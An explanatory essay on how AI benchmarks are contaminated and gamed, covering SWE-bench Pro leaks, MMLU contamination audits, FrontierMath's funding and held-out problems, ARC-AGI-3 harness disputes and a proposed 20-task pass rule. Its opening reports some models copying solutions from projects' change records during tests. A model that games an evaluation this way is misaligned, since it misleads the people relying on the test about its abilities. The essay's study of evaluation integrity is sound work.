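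Answers can leak during a test as well as before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. To prevent such copying in its own runs, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes every recorded change made after the original issue, as its *SWE-bench Verified* describes. A model could still remember a fix it saw in training.

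When SWE-bench Pro was new, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored more than 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith warn that part of this difference comes from SWE-bench Pro's harder tasks, not from leakage. They have no motive to defend the models, since they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They also accept that although a compromised benchmark can't establish that a model has an ability, this doesn't show that the model lacks it.

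### Rewording old questions and writing new ones

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied three kinds of check to MMLU using six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

The audit began with a web search for 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A question counted as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30 percent of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer. By this test, 13.8 percent of the questions were contaminated. The rate was 18.1 percent in science and mathematics and 66.7 percent in philosophy, though the philosophy figure is only six questions out of nine. A question found on the web was not necessarily in a model's training data. The audit also gives an "estimated performance gain" of 3 to 5 points from contamination, which it calculated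 by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, rather than by measuring it.

For the second check, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions twice, once as a paraphrase and once referring to people and things indirectly, by a property or an event instead of a name. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions, though results varied widely between models.

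| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |

Reddy M and Karmakar take the 7-point average drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. It could also mean that the indirect questions are harder, since a reader has to work out what each one refers to. They didn't test the new versions on people, or on models known not to have seen the benchmark. GPT-4o's score didn't fall on the indirect versions and rose 9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. The averages in the breakdown by subject also imply a drop of 11.5 points, which is inconsistent with the 7 points in the table.

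The third check hid part of each of the 513 questions. One version removed a wrong option, marked the correct one and asked the model to supply the missing text. The other removed a word for the model to fill in. The models reproduced the wrong option word for word 14.2 percent of the time and the missing word 47.4 percent of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar flagged a question if the model supplied the missing word or at least half of the option's wording. On average, they flagged 72.5 percent of questions.

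That figure can't be the share of leaked questions, because anyone who knows a subject can fill in many missing words from context, and wrong options often follow a pattern, such as a series of numbers. The comparison with chance assumes that a model guesses from its whole vocabulary, which no competent reader would do. Questions that no model could have seen would have given a proper baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to chance on the original questions and never reproduced a word or option exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of memorization, but a simpler and more likely explanation is that the automatic checks misread its answers.

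Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, built new tests instead. Every six months, their ArxivRollBench takes passages from recent research papers in eight fields and turns them into three kinds of question. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage or pick the passage that comes next. To estimate how far public benchmarks flatter a model, Liang and colleagues compare its public and private scores in the same field with

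2 × (public − private)/(public + private).

A model that scores 60 percent on the public test and 30 percent on the private one gets 2 × 30/90, or 0.67. The total is the average of this value over fields, plus a similar term for tests without a counterpart. Totals for the 14 listed models ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the Phi and Qwen models among the highest.

The formula does not reliably measure inflation, because the public and private tests differ in more than whether models could have seen them. The public tests mostly cover knowledge or problem solving, while the private ones cover how a text fits together. A model may be worse at ordering sentences than at answering physics questions without having cheated on either. Many of the private scores are also implausibly low. Guessing among four orders would score about 25 percent, yet Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1 and 4 percent, and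 Qwen3-14B did far worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Answers were limited to 50 tokens, so models that reason before answering may have run out of space. The private rankings may still be useful for comparing models, since they agree fairly well with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers (correlations range from 0.61 to 0.76). But the gaps between public and private scores are poor estimates of cheating.

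Sometimes contamination makes little difference. Mathis found that it modestly raised scores on mathematics problems at some levels of difficulty, and considers it unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematical reasoning. This fits what Bordt and colleagues found in their experiments, where further training removed most of the benefit of a few copies. A leak also adds little where a model already does well. If Tern can already translate 95 percent of such contracts, having seen this one can raise its chance of success by at most 5 percentage points.

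### Leaked tasks under an 8-of-10 rule

Leaks matter most to a pass rule when a system is too weak to pass without them. A system with a 60 percent chance of success on each task passes an 8-of-10 rule 17 percent of the time. Suppose three of the tasks have leaked and the system is now certain to succeed on them. It needs only five successes on the other seven, and the chance of that is

21(0.6)⁵(0.4)² + 7(0.6)⁶(0.4) + (0.6)⁷ ≈ 0.42.

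If five of the ten tasks have leaked, the weaker system needs to succeed on three of the other five, and its chance of passing is 68 percent. The table compares it with a stronger system that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and has seen the same leaks. The last column gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a system is the stronger of the two.

| Leaked tasks | Weaker system passes | Stronger system passes | Odds multiplied by |
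|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 93% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 95% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 42% | 97% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

A task whose test accepts almost anything has the same effect as a leaked one, so three weak tests, or two leaks and one weak test, would also raise the weaker system's chance of passing to 42 percent. Leaks that help without guaranteeing success distort the result less. If they raise the chance of success on each of three tasks from 60 to 80 percent, the system passes 28 percent of the time.

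Strict tests can make a stronger system fail while a weaker one passes. Suppose the tests for three of the ten tasks reject any solution that doesn't use a particular name, which the task description never mentions. A system that has never seen the official solutions can then succeed on at most seven tasks, so it always misses the threshold, however good it is. The weaker system still passes 42 percent of the time if it remembers those three solutions.

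The committee could drop the leaked tasks if it knew which they were. Requiring six of the remaining seven would bring the weaker system's chance of passing back down to 16 percent. But the stronger system would then pass 85 percent of the time instead of 93, because the battery is shorter.

The number of tasks to drop can depend on which check is used. Reddy M and Karmakar's web search flagged 13.8 percent of questions, while their test with hidden words and options flagged 72.5 percent. If a leak guaranteed success, the weaker system would pass about 27 percent of the time when each task had a 13.8 percent chance of having leaked, and 91 percent of the time when that chance was 72.5 percent. A committee that trusted the higher figure would drop about seven of its ten tasks. If it then required success on all three remaining tasks, the weaker system would pass 22 percent of the time and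 the stronger one would fail 27 percent of the time.

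## Designs meant to resist gaming, and how they have held up

After a leak, a committee can only drop the affected tasks, and a battery of ten soon has too few left. Test designers therefore try to prevent gaming in advance, but most of their measures stop one form of it and leave others possible.

### Held-out tasks and who can see them

Holding tasks back blocks contamination, because a developer can't train on tasks it has never seen, but it also keeps outsiders from checking them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and its makers have published only twelve of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released an update addressing errors in 42 percent of the problems.

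Secrecy also depends on who pays for the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It received the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was to hold back. Many contributing mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose it. On the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, but outsiders cannot inspect such an agreement.

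The held-out problems make it possible to check whether OpenAI's models gained from the company's access. If they did, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | Solutions OpenAI has | Score on those problems | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
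| Tiers 1 to 3 | 237 of 290 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 28 of 48 | 25% | 55% |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the 95 percent interval for the 10-point gap in the lower tiers runs from about −5 to 25 points, so an advantage large enough to change a verdict is still possible. OpenAI also has the text of the held-out problems in those tiers and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The Tier 4 evidence is more reassuring because Epoch AI withholds the problems there as well as the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, and that five of the eight were held out.

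ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts money from AI companies, but its policy gives donors no access to private tasks. Testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to the developer's computers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep any data, acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Leaks would matter less to a committee that used each set of tasks only once, but it would have to pay for new tasks every time.

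### Tasks written after training ends

A model can't have trained on a task that didn't yet exist. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, apply this idea to ordinary text. They collected 7,000 samples of newly published writing in July 2026, including fiction, news, physics papers and Python code, and measured how well 80 models predicted it. If a model gives the next token a probability *q*, recording that token takes −log₂ *q* bits. A token with a probability of 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits, and one that the model considers certain takes none. The score is the compression rate,

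100 × (bits needed) / (8 × bytes in the text),

and lower is better. A 1,000-byte text that takes 480 bits has a rate of 6 percent, which is also the best overall result, from Gemma-4-31B.

Tan and colleagues warn that using recently published texts doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't trained on them. The recorded publication and training cutoff dates may be incomplete, and the model may have trained on another copy of the same text. The risk also grows as the benchmark's texts age and new models train on them, so somebody has to keep replacing them. This makes scores from different months hard to compare.

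Compression works poorly as a task criterion for a pass rule because it suits only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, and has no natural line between success and failure. Across the 80 models, better compression of technical text went with higher MMLU scores (a rank correlation of −0.88). But a curve based on model size alone accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation in compression, and larger models also tend to do better on MMLU, so the correlation may partly reflect size. A committee can use the timing of the compression test without its scoring, by writing tasks after the developer has handed over a fixed version of the system. The tasks would then be new, although the developer could still have prepared the system for similar ones.

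### Variants from a generator

Some testers generate new versions of a task by computer. The organizers of a contest on the platform AIcrowd describe this in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. Contestants' programs work on small, randomly generated neural networks. For the final ranking, the organizers generate a fresh set from secret seeds, the numbers that start the random process, and award prizes based only on those results. They make the set large enough to separate close competitors, which is practical because generating more networks takes almost no resources.

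Fresh variants defeat a program that has memorized particular items, but they do little against one that has learned the generator's patterns. Spiesberger and colleagues' model, for example, improved on unseen questions from MuSR but not on other detective puzzles. Developers can also build their own generators. The ARC Prize Foundation believes they did so, deliberately or not, for its first two puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third benchmark, describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on its successful reasoning, possibly millions of times.

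Its published evidence is one transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into ARC's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but the public puzzles had been online for years, so it doesn't show that anybody ran such a loop.

### A judge who sets the work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, whose tasks are not revealed in advance. A judge designs several days of work to be done on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The subject might train as a call-center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Ng objects to fixed test sets because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least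 indirectly, and because any such set covers only a small part of intelligence.

A developer with no task list would have to prepare for remote work in general, which is close to what a claim of general capability means. The test also includes learning on the job, which most benchmarks leave out. But nobody can repeat it exactly. If one system passes as a call-center operator and another fails as a bookkeeper, the second may have had the harder job. A judge who knows the system could also choose work that suits it, or work it is sure to fail.

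Ng's test also uses only one task, so a system that could do half of all remote jobs would pass half the time. Having a skilled person do the same work helps control for difficulty, because the person would struggle with a badly designed job too. A committee could keep most of the openness by having ten judges each set one secret job and requiring eight successes. If it then published recordings of the sessions, outsiders could check the verdicts, but no later system could take the same test unprepared.

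### Rules about the system

Other measures restrict the candidate. The Marcus–Brundage terms limit the money and labor spent on each task, and Metaculus at first limited the number of SAT exams in the training data, but outsiders can rarely check what happened in training. As an indirect safeguard, ARC Prize expects a commercial service on its main leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers has to make its product good at many things. This excludes most small developers and doesn't stop a large one from also training on puzzles.

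Requiring a single system is meant to exclude a collection of specialist systems. ARC Prize gives every model the same prompt and no tools, but *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that a commercial service may use its own tools without testers seeing them. Testers can insist on one product and one version, but they can't tell from outside whether that product sends each request to a different specialist system.

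Fixing the number of attempts prevents a developer from entering repeatedly until it succeeds by luck. ARC Prize counts a single run, with no averaging, which saves money but leaves more to chance and doesn't show whether a system succeeds consistently. A fixed budget stops a developer from buying success with huge amounts of computing, if the organizers enforce it. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 runs in its table of GPT-6 Astra's results cost more. The cheapest cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, compared with about $13 per game attempted for human testers.

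### ARC-AGI-3 and scoring by learning efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 combines several of these measures with a score for how quickly a system learns. It consists of 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. Players get no instructions and have to work out even the aim of the game. The first level is easy, and in later levels players have to combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differed enough, they tested whether one program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

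ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and another 55 private for its own competition. Outside researchers can work only with the public ones, as *Schema* (2026) points out. For example, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports scores of 59.4 and 63.5 percent on the public games for a system with a custom harness, but its developers can't test it on the hidden games.

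About 500 members of the public tried the games at a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes as the baseline for each level the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that completes the level scores

(human actions / system's actions)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count more toward the score for the game, and testers stop a system that uses five times the human number of actions on a level.

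Counting actions penalizes systems that try moves until something works, as the top two entries in a 2025 preview competition largely did. But the score doesn't depend on how long a system reasons between moves or how much it practiced before the test. Two systems that each finish in 30 moves get the same score even if one has trained on a million similar games, a difference that is central to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

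ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. According to figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, or 42 percent. A person with a 42 percent chance of solving each of ten games would pass an 8-of-10 rule only about 2 percent of the time. A system that completes nearly every game therefore does far better than a typical tester.

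The baseline at launch was the second-best player. ARC Prize has since moved it to the median, partly because a lucky early choice could set a count that later players had little chance of matching. The scoring changes raised scores by only about half a point, but AI scores were then close to zero. The changes would probably make more difference to a system in the middle of the scale.

### Two harnesses and two verdicts

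The Decoder reported that every leading model ARC Prize tested at the launch in March 2026 scored below 1 percent. Scores rose within months. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on Astra, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
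|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Spring | 0.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

A committee might include ARC-AGI-3 as one of ten tasks and require a score of 85 percent, the threshold ARC Prize set for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra would miss that threshold by 22 points with the standard harness and clear it by 15 with the other harness. If Astra passed exactly seven of the remaining nine tasks, the choice of harness would decide whether it passed an 8-of-10 rule.

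The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7 percent at every setting, so the high score doesn't come from picking the luckiest of six runs. At the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

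OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its comparison may be less direct than it appears in the table, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8 and the title mentions only a tripling. This may be because OpenAI ran its own test on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use.

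This seems a sensible rule for a committee. A setting that every customer can switch on is part of the product, and a system that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that no human tester had. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms. Either choice is defensible if the committee makes it before the test. ARC Prize had planned to use no special harness for official scores, but began reporting both results after a developer objected. A committee that changed its pass rule in this way would appear to be doing so to suit a candidate.

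ARC Prize does not treat these scores as proof of AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof, and it wrote in its report on Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside games. This position is compatible with Chollet's statement in the spring, reported by Semafor, that rapid gains on the benchmark would be real progress toward AGI.

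### Preparing for games nobody has seen

The hidden games blocked memorization, but developers knew the format from the public ones. Opus 5 was the first model to make a large jump, which ARC Prize attributes to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, but results on Witness can't establish how Anthropic trained the model, and a single game is weak evidence.

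The competition gives clearer evidence that preparation works on hidden games. Entrants built systems for ARC-AGI-3 and submitted them for testing on games they hadn't seen. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. The runner-up was 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry in the 2025 preview scored 12.58 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score of 70.3 percent comes from a different set of hidden games, so it isn't strictly comparable with the winner's. But a committee that saw only the two scores could not tell which system was built for the contest.

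*ARC-AGI-3* argues that custom harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. In its example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another. But neither game is among the three that the report says the researchers had worked on. The harness apparently carried over to one new game and not the other, so the example supports only the weaker claim that harnesses don't always carry over.

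ARC Prize also checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, which requires knowing which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder than the public ones, while the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy allows a difference of up to 15 points when outside submissions are checked, so a leak that raised a score by 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

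### A specification for a battery of 20

A committee can combine these measures in a rule that requires success on 16 of 20 tasks. In the example in the table below, the committee publishes a list of 40 areas of work and draws 20 by lot for each test.

| Clause | Reason | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish 40 areas, draw 20 by lot and set one task in each | The result then describes all 40 areas with a known margin of error | Somebody chose the 40, and the result doesn't cover other work |
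| Require 16 successes and publish every result | Twenty tasks separate weak systems from strong ones better than ten do | The verdict ignores up to four failures, however bad |
| Have experts write the tasks after the developer hands over a fixed version | The tasks and answers can't be in the training data | Developers can practice for all 40 areas, and experts may reuse old material |
| In ten of the areas, use invented rules, such as a made-up tax code | The system has to learn something during the test | Developers can practice learning made-up rules |
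| Let no AI developer own, fund or preview the tasks, and publish them after one use | Nobody gets the access that OpenAI had to FrontierMath, and outsiders can find faults | New tasks are expensive, and testing a commercial service still exposes them to its developer |
| Have three professionals try each task first, and replace it unless two succeed | This exposes missing instructions and tests that reject good work | It may miss tests that accept bad work, and three more people know the task |
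| Have two judges score each result without knowing who produced it, and require both to approve | Judges can't favor or punish a machine | The style of the work may give the machine away |
| Test one version in a harness fixed in advance, with only the features open to all customers | This excludes software built for the test | A commercial service may secretly switch between specialists |
| Count one attempt per task within a fixed budget, then publish two more runs that don't count | Extra tries can't produce a pass, and readers can see how consistent the system is | The counted attempt may be lucky or unlucky |
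| Register each entry beforehand and allow a developer one per year | A developer can't enter repeatedly and announce only its best result | It can rehearse in private |
| Prepare an older system that nobody considers general, and give it the same tasks | This measures how far targeted training alone can go | The developer may have spent far more on preparation than the committee can |

The last clause addresses the weakness that the others leave largely open. Suppose general systems succeed on 90 percent of such tasks. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by about 19 if narrow systems succeed on 60 percent, but by only about 1.5 if practice has raised their rate to 80 percent. The older system might still fail with 15 successes, so the committee should publish the older system's count beside the candidate's. A score of 15 out of 20 from a system that nobody considers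 general would weaken the candidate's claim almost as much as a pass would.
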